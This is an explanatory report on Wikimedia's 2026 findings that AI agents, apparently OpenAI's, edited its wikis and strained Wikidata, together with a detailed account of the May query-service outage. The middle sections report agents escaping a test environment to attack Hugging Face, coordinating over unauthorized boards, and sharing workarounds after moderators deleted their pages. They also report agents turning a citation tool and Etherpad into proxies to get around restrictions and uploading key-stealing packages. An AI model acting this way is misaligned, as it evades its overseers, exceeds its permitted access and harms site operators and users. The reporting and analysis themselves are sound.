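# How Wikimedia responded to AI agents after tracing abuse of its sites to OpenAI in October 2026

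## Who governs Wikimedia's sites and why automated traffic strains them

The Wikimedia Foundation is the US nonprofit that runs the servers, software and legal affairs of Wikipedia and its sister sites. On 5 October 2026 it announced that AI agents had misused those sites, and that it believed OpenAI had operated them. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as web requests or edits, with little step-by-step human direction. The Foundation thought the agents' traffic might have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026. By October, the Foundation and the volunteers who write Wikipedia had already spent more than a year tightening their rules for automated visitors, chiefly because other programs were copying the sites' pages in bulk to train AI models. Many of the blocks, request limits and approval rules that agents now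 encounter on Wikipedia therefore predate the October findings.

### The Foundation and the volunteer communities

Wikipedia started in 2001, and the Wikimedia Foundation followed in 2003 to host the sites, raise money and build tools for the editors, according to *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides from July 2025 by Petrillo and Müller, two of the Foundation's product staff. The encyclopedia now has more than 67 million articles in some 300 languages, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, a report for the security news site The Record. Each language edition is a separate wiki, a site whose visitors can edit its pages, with its own editors and rules. The Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 put the readership at about 1.5 billion a month, counting devices as a stand-in for people, and the number of editors at about 273,000.

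Programs make heavy use of two of Wikipedia's sister sites. Wikimedia Commons held 144 million images, videos and other files by April 2025, according to Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto's *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025). Wikidata is a database of facts, and its public Query Service answers structured questions, such as which bridges in Norway date from before 1900. Programs can request data from both sites or edit them through an API, an interface meant for software rather than people. A volunteer developer who signs as Anomie wrote in a comment on the Mueller article that one such interface, the Action API, handles 10,000 requests a second and powers "tons of existing tools".

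The volunteers on each wiki write its editorial rules, approve or refuse automated accounts, and elect the administrators who can block accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation controls access to the servers. Its engineers can refuse traffic from a network address before any editor sees it, and its lawyers maintain the terms of use. The Foundation also has separate policies on crawling, the APIs and how programs must identify themselves.

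The authority of the communities and that of the Foundation overlap in the bot flag, a user right that a community gives to an approved automated account. Tweed (2026), in *New global API rate limits*, told developers that a flag from any one wiki also exempts its holder on all wikis from the request limits that the Foundation announced in March 2026. The volunteers of one small wiki can thus exempt an account from limits on the Foundation's servers. An AI agent can come under both authorities within minutes if it edits without approval, which is a matter for that wiki's administrators, and then sends a flood of requests, which the Foundation's engineers have to handle.

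The volunteers also have power over the Foundation because they can leave and take a copy of all the content with them. HaeB, a volunteer on *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, made this point in the same discussion in April 2025. The Foundation's guiding principles support anyone's right to copy the content and start a rival site with it, "regardless of motivation or purpose". Some Spanish-language editors did so in 2002, partly over fears of advertising, and HaeB thinks the possibility that it could happen again is a major reason Wikipedia still carries no ads. If the Foundation closed off every route to a full copy, it would stop some scrapers but also weaken the volunteers' best safeguard against the Foundation itself.

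### Scrapers, bots and AI agents

A scraper, or crawler, is a program that collects pages or data in bulk. Scrapers don't edit, so they don't need any community's approval, and the Foundation restrains them through its policies and server limits. Researchers and search companies have always scraped Wikipedia, as Petrillo and Müller point out, and search engines sent readers back in return. In their account, the amount of scraping has grown, the programs send requests more often, the companies behind them credit Wikipedia less often, and more of the programs are disguised as something else.

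On Wikimedia's sites, a bot is an account that edits automatically, and its operator has to disclose it and get the community's approval. A typical bot repeats one narrow job, such as repairing dead links, so volunteers can judge the job in advance and check the results afterwards. An AI agent is harder to review this way because it may read thousands of pages in one hour and start editing in the next, and the person who launched it may not have known it would do either.

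The word "bot" causes some confusion because the Foundation's engineers use it more loosely in their traffic figures, where it means any automated visitor. Most of the growth they report comes from scrapers. The approved editing accounts are the kind of automation the Foundation wants to protect.

A server has to tell these programs apart before it can treat them differently. Its main clue is the User-Agent, a text label that a program sends with each web request to state what it is, but anyone can falsify it. Petrillo and Müller give the example of a program that falsely calls itself "AIbot". A rate limit, which caps the number of requests one client may make in a given time, also depends on identifying the client. The server refuses requests above the cap with the error code 429, but if a scraper spreads its requests over a thousand addresses, it looks like a thousand light users.

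Scrapers increasingly use residential proxies, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's page on responsible reuse at MediaWiki, the documentation site for its wiki software. A proxy is a server that fetches something from another site on a client's behalf, so the request appears to come from the proxy. A residential proxy has the IP address of an ordinary household. If the Foundation blocks such addresses, it risks blocking real readers too.

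Some automated traffic looks human enough to distort Wikipedia's own statistics. In May and June 2025, readership seemed to jump, with much of the increase coming from Brazil. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation explained in a blog post, which heise online reported in *Wikipedia*, that a large part of the extra visits came from programs designed to look human. The engineers discovered this only after updating their detection system and rechecking traffic from March to August.

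### Why a scraper costs more than a reader

The Foundation built its network around people's reading habits. In mid-2025 it had two main data centers and five smaller caching centers around the world, which together served about 25 billion pageviews a month. A reader's request for an article goes first to a nearby center. If someone else in the region has opened the same article recently, that center sends back the copy it saved, or cached. If not, the request goes on to a main data center, which looks up the page and returns it, and the nearby center keeps a copy for later requests.

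Caching works because people tend to read the same pages at the same time, so one resource-intensive lookup can serve many thousands of readers. A scraper that works through every page it can find requests many articles that nobody in the region has opened for months. Far more of its requests therefore go to a main data center, and the cached copies are of little use because few readers will want those pages.

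Popular pages can also create extra work for the servers. When a big story breaks, editors keep changing the article, and every change makes the stored copies out of date. Petrillo and Müller show the spike in traffic on 8 May 2025, when the Catholic Church announced the election of Pope Leo XIV. The network can absorb such spikes if it has spare capacity.

The Foundation's best-known figures on automated traffic come from the article that Mueller and colleagues published on 1 April 2025. While moving some systems, the engineers noticed that only a fraction of the traffic reaching the main data centers ran JavaScript, the code a normal browser executes when it loads a page. At least 65% of this traffic, the most expensive to serve, came from automated programs, which accounted for only about 35% of pageviews. The two shares imply that an automated pageview generates about three and a half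 times as much expensive traffic as a human one. This ratio is approximate because scrapers also make requests that do not count as pageviews. The 65% is a minimum because a scraper that drives a real browser runs JavaScript and could pass for a person.

The third figure from April 2025 is a 50% rise in bandwidth since January 2024, and people often repeat it too broadly. Mueller and colleagues gave it only for downloads of multimedia files, and attributed it largely to programs collecting images from Commons for AI models. By July 2025 Petrillo and Müller were describing it as a rise in overall bandwidth use. The Foundation did the same in its October 2026 statement, which Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) covers at length. The narrower version is the original and is safer to use. It reflects the strain that large files put on network connections, whereas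 the 65% figure reflects the load that rarely read pages put on the main data centers.

When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his page on English Wikipedia drew more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled without trouble. But quite a few visitors also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a small number of the Foundation's internet connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some users until engineers rerouted the traffic. People caused this surge, but Mueller and colleagues argue that a year of image scraping had already used up much of the network's room to absorb it.

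Newer numbers are scarce. The MediaWiki page still gave the same 65% and 35% in March 2026. That month Tweed reported that about 33% of requests to the Foundation's APIs were unidentified. This figure is more recent, but it counts unidentified requests whether or not they cause harm. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Foundation wrote of "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" but gave no figure.

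One of the plan's targets is to halve the time that site reliability engineers, who keep the servers running, spend fighting scrapers, according to Datta (2026) in *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*, a guide that *The Signpost* published in May 2026. Some of that work doesn't involve articles. Mueller and colleagues found that scrapers follow any link they come across, including links to the Foundation's bug tracker and code review platform.

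Readers' donations have long paid for the servers, and *Mining the commons*, an article on AI companies' use of Wikipedia, argues that donors now subsidize the training of commercial AI models without knowing it. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* says human pageviews were 8% lower from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Only about one reader in two hundred donates, and fewer visits give Wikimedia fewer chances to ask for money, while the cost of serving scrapers does not depend on how many people read.

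Within Wikimedia, HaeB put part of the blame on the Foundation in April 2025. HaeB pointed out that anyone who wants Wikipedia's text can download it as a dump, a single large file that spares the servers millions of separate requests. The Foundation had offered no public dump of the media files on Commons for over a decade, so a company that wanted the images had no considerate way to get them. HaeB called the Foundation's approach "all stick no carrot" because it was planning enforcement before it had supplied an alternative.

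Mueller accepted part of this in her reply. She wrote that dumps of Commons might well help developers and researchers, but that companies that scrape the whole web want tools that work on every site and are unlikely to adopt a special method for one. The Foundation was also seeing programs scrape material that it already offered in dumps or through Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid data service for companies that reuse its content in bulk. This is evidence against the missing Commons dump being the main cause. The missing dump may explain a good part of the demand for images, but it cannot explain why programs crawl text that anyone can download in one piece, let alone a bug tracker.

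### Why the Foundation looked for AI agents in 2026

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 raised a different worry from that of programs copying pages. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken out of a closed security test, got onto the internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Scientific American, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). In early September independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, and had used it as a message board while OpenAI was testing them (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). TechSpot had to correct descriptions of DseWiki as the German Wikipedia. It is not a Wikimedia site, but it lets visitors edit its pages in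 much the same way. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Within days volunteers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though Axios cautioned that most of the finds were small and that nobody had independently confirmed many of them (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). After such reports the Foundation, which runs some of the world's largest openly editable sites, began an investigation "to see whether Wikimedia websites had been similarly affected", concentrating on agents that OpenAI operated.

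## What the Foundation found and how OpenAI answered

Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, published the results of the investigation on 5 October 2026 under the title *OpenAI rogue agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*. She described unapproved edits to wikis, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool called Etherpad, and a large volume of automated traffic. Her team found no evidence that the agents had compromised the Foundation's systems or data.

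The word "rogue" comes from news coverage and has no technical definition, as the AI consultant Januschewsky noted in *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten* (2026). It refers to an agent that acts outside the limits its operator intended, for example by working around a restriction. It doesn't imply that an outsider hijacked the agents.

The Foundation's confidence varied within the statement. The title names OpenAI outright, and Reuters reported that the Foundation could "confirm" it had discovered activity by OpenAI's agents, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). But as Bot Mutiny pointed out, Deckelmann attributed each kind of activity only to agents that the Foundation "believes" OpenAI ran. The weaker wording is safer to rely on because the Foundation can see the requests that reach its servers but not who ran the program that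 sent them.

The Foundation believes that OpenAI itself, not a customer, operated these agents. Anyone can pay to build an agent on one of OpenAI's models, and if that agent misbehaves, much of the responsibility lies with the customer. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Bri Frost of the training company Cloud Range, who thinks things tend to go wrong when inexperienced users give agents open-ended tasks. That may be true in general, but it would not explain misconduct by agents that the developer was running.

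### The edits and the citation tool

Almost all the edits were tests on sandbox pages, where editors can practice or try out wiki code without touching an article. A wiki saves sandbox edits like any others, and anyone can open the pages, but ordinary readers have no reason to. Deckelmann wrote that none of the edits appeared on "pages with visibility to general readers". Some of the coverage garbled this. TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* describes the affected sites as non-public, and Greig wrote that the edits "were not published", which could suggest that someone stopped them in time.

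A person or program that makes a test edit does little harm, but learns that the site accepts its changes. On DseWiki, the German-language wiki, agents that could edit went on to fill pages with messages to one another.

A few edits were more serious because they changed the configuration of a citation tool. Such tools typically fetch a source from its web address and fill in the title, author and date for the editor. Someone could also use such a tool as a proxy, to fetch pages for another purpose. The Foundation believes this was the aim of the edits, which it called "potentially malicious".

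The reasons an agent would want a proxy can only be inferred. Some websites refuse requests from AI companies' addresses but might accept one from Wikimedia. An agent may also be working in a test environment that lets it reach only certain sites, and could use one of them to reach the rest. The second explanation fits eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, which reports that researchers found agents on DseWiki discussing how to get around their restrictions.

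The Foundation can be certain that someone changed the configuration, because the wiki recorded it. It is less certain about the purpose, which it inferred from the changes, although the attempts to turn Etherpad into a proxy make its interpretation more likely. Whether the changes worked is harder to tell. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, Deckelmann calls the Etherpad attempts unsuccessful but writes only of what the citation-tool edits "were intended" to do. Her general finding that nobody compromised the Foundation's systems does not quite settle whether those edits worked, because a tool could fetch a few outside pages for an agent without anyone breaking into it.

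The volunteer communities' rules require bots to be approved, but nobody had asked the communities to approve the agents. This complaint would stand even if the agents were not OpenAI's, because any unapproved automated editing breaks those rules.

### Etherpad

Etherpad is open-source software that lets several people write in the same document at once. The Foundation hosts a public copy for the volunteers. Several agents tried to compromise this copy and to fetch data from other websites through it, and Deckelmann reported that they failed at both. Other agents used Etherpad much as a person would, writing notes about their tasks. The Foundation said that OpenAI "likely" operated these agents too.

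The notes worried the Foundation because OpenAI's agents had already used shared pages to work together. They had coordinated their July attack on Hugging Face over several days through an unauthorized message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Januschewsky, summarizing the investigation, writes that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

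The agents on DseWiki had also persisted when the site's moderators began deleting their pages in June. One agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page, Fortune (2026) reported. Agents could use a public notepad in the same way, since any agent that knows a document's address can read what another has left there.

The Foundation found no evidence that this had happened on its systems. The notes "did not appear to turn into coordination", Deckelmann wrote. TechSpot nevertheless reported that the agents had apparently used Wikimedia's pages to fetch outside data or try to coordinate. The Foundation's caution is reasonable. A note that an agent writes for its own later use can look just like one it leaves for others, so an investigator would need to know whether a second agent had read the note and acted on it.

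### Automated traffic and the May outage

The agents made millions of requests to the Foundation's public APIs and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. The Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to the partial outage of the Query Service in May 2026.

The Foundation objects to the volume of the traffic and the difficulty of telling whose it was. The activity did not require a break-in or a community's approval.

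Millions of requests is not a large number for Wikimedia as a whole. A volunteer developer wrote in 2025 that one of its interfaces handles 10,000 requests a second. At that rate, five million requests amount to a little over eight minutes of that interface's normal work. The queries matter more because a complicated one can occupy the Query Service's database for much longer than a request for a single page, and the service has far less spare capacity than the network that delivers articles.

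Even so, the published figures cannot show that the agents caused the outage. It lasted just under 95 hours, from 7 to 11 May, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which draws on the Foundation's incident report. If the agents had sent 500,000 queries, all during the outage, the average would have been about one and a half queries a second. How much of a burden that would have been depends on how difficult the queries were. The agents may also have sent many of them in other weeks.

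The incident report blamed "aggressive web scrapers" and did not name OpenAI. According to Novaknown, the Foundation had not said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that its engineers eventually found in their logs. The link to OpenAI therefore comes from the October investigation, and the Foundation presented it as a possibility.

Several news reports made the link between the agents and the outage sound firmer. Reuters wrote that, by the Foundation's account, the agents' visits and queries seemed to have triggered the disruption, which is a stronger claim than "may have contributed". TechSpot reported that the Foundation started its investigation after the outage. The outage was in May and the investigation began in September, but the Foundation said it was prompted by a series of reports about AI agents on other websites.

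Januschewsky notes that the outage happened in May, the month in which OpenAI has said its agents' misbehavior began. Januschewsky dates the outage to 13 May, two days after it ended according to the incident report, but the month is correct. The blog rightly does not treat the timing as proof of a connection. The timing shows at most that agents of the relevant kind were active around when the outage happened, as were the other scrapers straining the sites.

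### Why the Foundation blames OpenAI

According to Novaknown, the Foundation relied on its own investigation and on research by METR, Transluce (a lab that studies AI systems) and "Ruby Hack". Greig, Muncaster and Bot Mutiny do not mention any of the three.

Novaknown calls all three outside groups, but Ruby Hack is probably a report. The name matches the website where Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* on 11 September. RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May, the day the Wikidata outage ended, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it. The agents tried to steal users' access keys and ran their own code on a related documentation site. Kitts and colleagues believe these were internal OpenAI agents.

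Their reasoning helps in judging the Foundation's. They worked only from the packages that the agents had left in public, without access to the agents' recorded reasoning. They found that the agents were carrying out web-lookup tasks, and that the case overlapped heavily with what had happened on DseWiki. An agent looking up an answer on the web has an obvious reason to query Wikidata, and to look for a proxy when it cannot reach a page directly.

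The evidence is strongest in the DseWiki case. Fortune reported that roughly half of the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, though anybody could choose such a name. According to eSecurity Planet, researchers also traced 98.5% of the suspected edits to addresses on Microsoft Azure, but anyone can rent computers on that cloud service. Visits from addresses associated with OpenAI and related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches web pages for ChatGPT, were stronger evidence. Each of these clues was open to doubt by itself, but together they pointed to OpenAI, which later acknowledged the episode.

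Later investigators have therefore been able to compare new cases with one that OpenAI had already admitted. If the agents on Wikimedia's sites used similar account names, network addresses or methods, the Foundation had good grounds for its belief. But a resemblance is weaker evidence than an operator's own records, and it becomes weaker as more people read about the agents' habits and can imitate them.

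METR's contribution is harder to assess. Its August report covers the attack on Hugging Face, and Januschewsky notes that, according to the New York Times, OpenAI had restricted that inquiry to the week of the attack. If the Foundation used this work, it could have shown how OpenAI's agents behave, but it could hardly have shown that they were on Wikimedia's sites in May.

In the week before the statement, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had scraped data from the websites of more than 50 public and private organizations over six months of 2026, according to Greig. This is not direct evidence for the Foundation's account, but it makes the account more plausible, because extensive crawling of Wikidata and Commons would be consistent with that behavior.

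### What outsiders can check

The Foundation published a list of the edits as a data file, which Greig's article links to. The file's name includes the date 4 October 2026, the day before the statement. Outsiders can check this part of the evidence most easily, because a wiki keeps a public history of every page. Unless an administrator has since deleted the page, readers can see what an edit changed, when it was made and which account made it. They can then judge whether the sandbox edits look like tests and whether the changes to the citation tool look like an attempt to create a proxy.

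The page histories don't show who operated the accounts. The strongest evidence of that would be the network addresses behind the edits and the pattern of requests around them, but the Foundation keeps the server logs containing this data private to protect its readers and editors. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the edits exist but must take the attribution largely on trust.

The public has less evidence about Etherpad and the automated traffic. A failed attempt to misuse Etherpad leaves traces mainly in the server's logs. The public incident report on the May outage gives times and causes, but it does not name OpenAI, so it cannot confirm a link to the company.

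OpenAI is in a much better position to check the findings. It can search its agents' records for the times and text of the listed edits, and count the queries its agents sent to Wikidata in early May. It could then confirm or rule out its responsibility for most of what Deckelmann described. To judge whether the queries helped cause the outage, OpenAI would also have to compare its count with the Foundation's measurements of the load on the service.

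Deckelmann wrote that she was concerned about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Although the Foundation has its own security staff, it connected the traffic to OpenAI only in the autumn, after others had described how the agents behaved. The operator of a small website would have little chance of making that connection.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the attribution. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Reuters that the company appreciated the Foundation's "detailed findings", was working with it to analyze the activity, and would continue to share relevant information. Greig also asked for comment but received none.

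On 7 October OpenAI was more specific about the outage. It said its inquiry was continuing but had so far not established that its activity affected Wikimedia's operations in May, according to *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов со сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. Januschewsky writes that The Verge carried a similar answer.

OpenAI said it could not yet confirm that its agents had contributed to the outage, but it did not rule this out. Its reply is therefore compatible with the Foundation's statement that the agents may have contributed. OpenAI addressed only the outage, leaving open whether its agents had edited the wikis or tried to misuse Etherpad.

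OpenAI was searching records for unintended agent activity at the time. It has said that the review covers 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. The search may be difficult partly because OpenAI had not watched the agents closely while they worked. Januschewsky cites a New York Times report that nobody noticed the agents' misbehavior for two months. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had not been monitoring the agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. The company believes such monitoring would have alerted its safety staff more than a day before the attack.

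It is unclear whether OpenAI had warned the Foundation, which had not said as of 7 October whether it had received a notice. Novaknown reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity". OpenAI sends these notices when, among other things, its agents have impaired a service's availability, and it may do so even if it cannot tell whether the data they obtained was public. Wikimedia would seem to qualify for a notice if the agents did contribute to the outage.

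Januschewsky goes further and states that the Foundation, not OpenAI, reported the activity. The Foundation did tell the public, but OpenAI could still have notified it privately before then. A detailed notice is unlikely, because the Foundation wrote that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents. It would have had little reason to write that if OpenAI had told it which agents had been on its sites.

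In late September, OpenAI paused training of its newest models after its agents had probed US government websites, and promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause was its largest known step in these weeks, but it came before the Foundation published its findings and was not a response to them. Greig reported that on the day of publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in an interview with Politico that AI's benefits justify putting up with some harm. Altman was speaking about AI in general, and Greig does not present the remark as an answer to the Foundation.

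### What the Foundation did next

In its statement of 5 October, the Foundation set out what it had found and called on AI companies to change how their agents behave. Bot Mutiny, Greig and Muncaster report no new block, rate limit or repair in the statement. Deckelmann conceded that agents pose "challenges that no one has solutions for".

Wikimedia probably had little to repair. Tests on sandbox pages can stay there without misleading anyone, and editors can reverse a change to the citation tool's configuration like any other edit. The page histories of the listed edits would show whether and when someone reversed them. The failed attempts on Etherpad left no known damage, though the Foundation may have tightened the tool's security without announcing it, as operators often do when details could help the next attacker.

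Deckelmann was more concerned about what agents might do in the future. She warned that they could find and exploit security flaws or make misleading edits on a large scale, and that volunteers and the Foundation's security staff would have to find and undo the damage. She also wrote that the Foundation was already paying for the rise in automated activity.

The joint analysis with OpenAI was the main work still under way after the statement. On 12 October Januschewsky still described the attribution as the Foundation's own assessment, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

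## The May 2026 outage and the emergency limits

The partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service lasted from 15:10 UTC on 7 May 2026 to 13:50 UTC on 11 May. At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were returning data more than 20 hours old. Novaknown takes these figures from the Foundation's incident report, which the engineers filed under 13 May. That probably explains why one later account puts the outage on that day.

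As they worked, the engineers also kept a record in *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), a ticket in Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public bug tracker. They blamed scrapers there too and did not mention OpenAI. The Foundation did not raise a possible link to the company until October.

### How the service failed

Wikidata's two main parts are a wiki, where people and bots edit the facts, and a database called Blazegraph, which holds a copy of those facts and answers queries. An updater program carries each edit from the wiki to the database. The Foundation runs database servers in Virginia and Dallas. The trouble in May was in Virginia, and the Dallas servers were unaffected when the engineers opened their ticket.

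Blazegraph can look up one person's date of birth with almost no work, but it may have to examine millions of facts to answer a query that follows chains of links between items. It held more than 16 billion facts before the Foundation split the database, according to Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*, and the total was growing by about a billion a year.

On 7 May, scrapers sent the service more work than the Virginia servers could handle, and queries from many users began to time out. The overload was the first of two faults the engineers identified.

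The second fault was that the service's throttle had no exemption for the updater. The throttle was a token bucket, which gives each client an allowance that refills at a steady rate. Requests use up the allowance, and the server refuses any more once it is gone. When the database became overloaded, the throttle refused the Foundation's own updates along with other requests, and the service's copy of Wikidata fell further and further behind. Unlike people who got an error, those who got an answer could be reading outdated facts without realizing that something was wrong.

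The delay then spread to the wiki through a rule called maxlag. Bots that follow the rule send a maximum acceptable delay with their requests. If the servers are further behind than that, the wiki refuses the request and the bot waits. An engineer explained in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* that Wikidata starts holding these bots back when the query database stays more than about ten minutes behind the wiki. People can still edit by hand because the rule gives them priority.

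Maxlag was a poor fit for this outage. The Foundation's engineers had decided to count the query service's delay toward it after two incidents in which very fast editing overloaded the service, as they recorded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rate limiting of edits on WDQS*. Slowing bots makes sense when their edits cause the overload, but in May the load came from programs that were reading. Delaying edits by the approved bots that followed the rule gave the updater less to catch up on without stopping the scrapers' queries.

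### How engineers responded

By 17:00 UTC on 7 May, less than two hours after the outage began, all the Virginia servers were further behind than the Foundation's reliability target allowed. The engineers identified a group of scrapers and limited their requests. Fewer queries timed out after that, but the data kept getting older, which suggested that the scrapers were not the only cause.

At 09:44 UTC on Friday, 8 May, an engineer took the main Virginia servers out of rotation. They stopped receiving outside queries, so the updater could work through its backlog. The engineer put them back at 10:51.

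Bot operators seem to have noticed the improvement. One wrote in the Pywikibot ticket that the lag had dropped from 51 minutes to a normal five seconds at 10:00 UTC, then started climbing again shortly after 11:00. The surviving copy of the comment has no date, but the times closely fit the events of 8 May. The improvement did not last because the scrapers could reach the servers again as soon as the servers were back in service. A server that was up to date when the outage began could not have been 20 hours behind until after 11:00 that Friday, so the worst lag came after this first attempt at a repair.

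As the delay grew again, the engineers applied strict rate limits worldwide at the network edge, the outer layer of servers that receives requests before they reach the database. Requests refused there put no load on the database, whereas Blazegraph's own throttle can act only on requests that have already reached it.

One engineer had also written a small patch that would let the updater bypass the throttle, but did not want to install it just before a weekend without thinking through the side effects. This caution was reasonable because the patch would have kept the data fresher but added load to a database that was already struggling, and it would not have stopped the scrapers. For the time being, the engineers planned to apply limits manually and force-restart Blazegraph when necessary.

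The outage continued through the weekend. On Monday, 11 May, the engineers searched the query service's own logs, both stored and live, and found a scraper they had missed. They wrote a rule to limit requests that matched its characteristics, and the rate of timeouts returned to normal. They then removed the servers that were furthest behind from rotation and returned each one once it had caught up. When they reported this on the ticket, fewer than 5% of queries were failing.

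### Why the monitoring sample missed a scraper

The engineers had based Friday's limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all of Wikimedia's sites. Sampling keeps the records small enough to search quickly. It works well for finding a client that sends an enormous number of requests, but much less well for finding one that sends a moderate number of very demanding queries.

The following figures are illustrative, not measurements from May. Suppose a scraper sends 2,000 resource-intensive queries an hour. A sample of one request in 128 would include about 16 of them. Wikimedia's Action API alone, at 10,000 requests a second, would add about 281,000 records to the sample in the same hour. The scraper would almost certainly appear in the sample, but an engineer looking for the busiest clients would have no reason to notice it.

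If it spread its queries over 500 network addresses, it would be even harder to see. Each address would then send four queries an hour, and on average only about one address in 32 would leave a record in a given hour. An engineer could still group the records by another feature, such as the User-Agent label or the form of the query, but would first need to know which feature to look for.

The sample is also misleading if engineers use it only to count requests. Suppose that in one hour a scraper sends 2,000 queries that take 60 seconds each, while ordinary users send 100,000 that take a twentieth of a second each. The scraper sends about 2% of the queries but takes up 96% of the database's working time. On average, about 33 of its queries are running at any moment, compared with one or two from everybody else.

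The engineers wrote only that the sample had not "captured" the scraper. That could mean that the sample held no records of it or that nobody recognized the ones it held. The engineers have not published the scraper's request rate, so outsiders cannot tell which. In either case, the query service's own logs were a better place to look, because they did not mix the scraper's requests with other Wikimedia traffic and engineers could see which queries were timing out.

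### The November 2025 overload

The Foundation's engineers had faced much the same problem six months earlier. On 10 November 2025 the query service fell behind twice, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025). The first spike lasted about 20 minutes and affected only the Dallas data center. The second lasted from about 16:45 to 19:00 UTC and affected both data centers.

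The engineers didn't find any obviously abusive traffic with their usual tools that day either, so two engineers searched the database's log for bad queries. They banned one client that had a very generic User-Agent and seemed to send only malformed queries. The load had already gone down by then, and they could not tell whether the ban helped. In May, timeouts returned to normal after the engineers limited the scraper they had found, which is much better evidence that they had the right client.

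One of the engineers closed the November ticket after creating follow-up tasks to repair a dashboard for the logs and to ban some abusive queries in advance. The engineer expected these tasks to leave the team better prepared, but it is unclear whether anyone had finished them by May. The engineers already knew in November that their usual tools could miss the source of an overload and that the database's log was worth searching, but in May they didn't search it thoroughly until the fifth calendar day.

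### The effect on legitimate users

On the Saturday of the outage, a user complained on Wikidata's *Report a technical problem/WDQS and Search* page that fetching a list of cats had taken 65 seconds and that they sometimes got an error page instead of a result.

The emergency limits affected legitimate users as well as scrapers, and the engineers later lifted them, according to Novaknown. An emergency block in January had also affected legitimate users. The number of people affected in May and the date the limits were lifted are not known. Some mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid when engineers work from a sample of request counts, because a researcher who sends many quick queries can look worse than a scraper that sends fewer but much heavier ones.

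Bot operators had trouble for weeks before the outage, and some dated the start to 25 March. An engineer replied that the service had been under heavy load since 2 April, and that several clients had kept up the strain for five days in ways the automatic defenses could not handle. Pywikibot, a widely used toolkit for writing bots, stops after 15 tries by default. One operator wrote that their bots crashed regularly and that other volunteers were asking for a fix, when the bots were only following the rule.

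Several volunteers also blamed QuickStatements 3.0, a bulk editing tool, because one user was importing a large set of library data with it. The tool's developer confirmed that it did not handle maxlag directly, since it edits through a different API, although that API limited each user to 90 edits a minute. Another participant then pointed out that the lag was rising on a day when people were hardly using the tool. If these comments date from 8 May, scrapers were overloading the database at the time.

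This is a problem for a rule that relies on cooperation. In February 2020, a developer warned on Wikimedia Phabricator that if the lag was always above the recommended limit, bot owners would start to ignore the limit, and would be right to. If they do, the Foundation loses a way to slow editing when editing does cause the lag.

### Repairs after the outage

As follow-up work, the engineers planned to add instructions to their emergency guides for searching the logs in real time, exempt the updater from the throttle, and look for better ways to analyze the query service's traffic as it arrives. In the longer term, one of them wanted to move throttling out of the query service and into a gateway that requests pass through first.

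The throttle had stopped the updater once before, on 8 August 2017, as an engineer reported on Wikimedia Phabricator (2017). That engineer thought it more important to make the updater recover properly than to treat it as a special case, but another replied that updates should "definitely be excluded". Almost nine years later, the updater still had no exemption. The exemption would stop heavy reading from causing updates to be refused, though a busy enough database can still fall behind without refusing any.

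High lag returned that summer. Users reported on Wikidata that it was stopping bots on 15 July and again on 28 July. These reports show that the service remained fragile, but the users did not give a cause, so it is unclear whether the repairs had failed.

### Replacing Blazegraph

The database's age is a large part of the reason. Wikidata opened its query service in 2015. *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, an article in *The Signpost* (Bluerasberry, 2026), reports that Amazon hired Blazegraph's developers soon afterward and that the version Wikidata uses has had no significant update since. The Wikidata Platform team, the Foundation staff now responsible for the service, says in Wikidata's *New Database Backend for WDQS* that maintenance ended in 2018. The team counts about one incident a week that causes the service to miss its reliability targets, though May's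 outage was unusually long.

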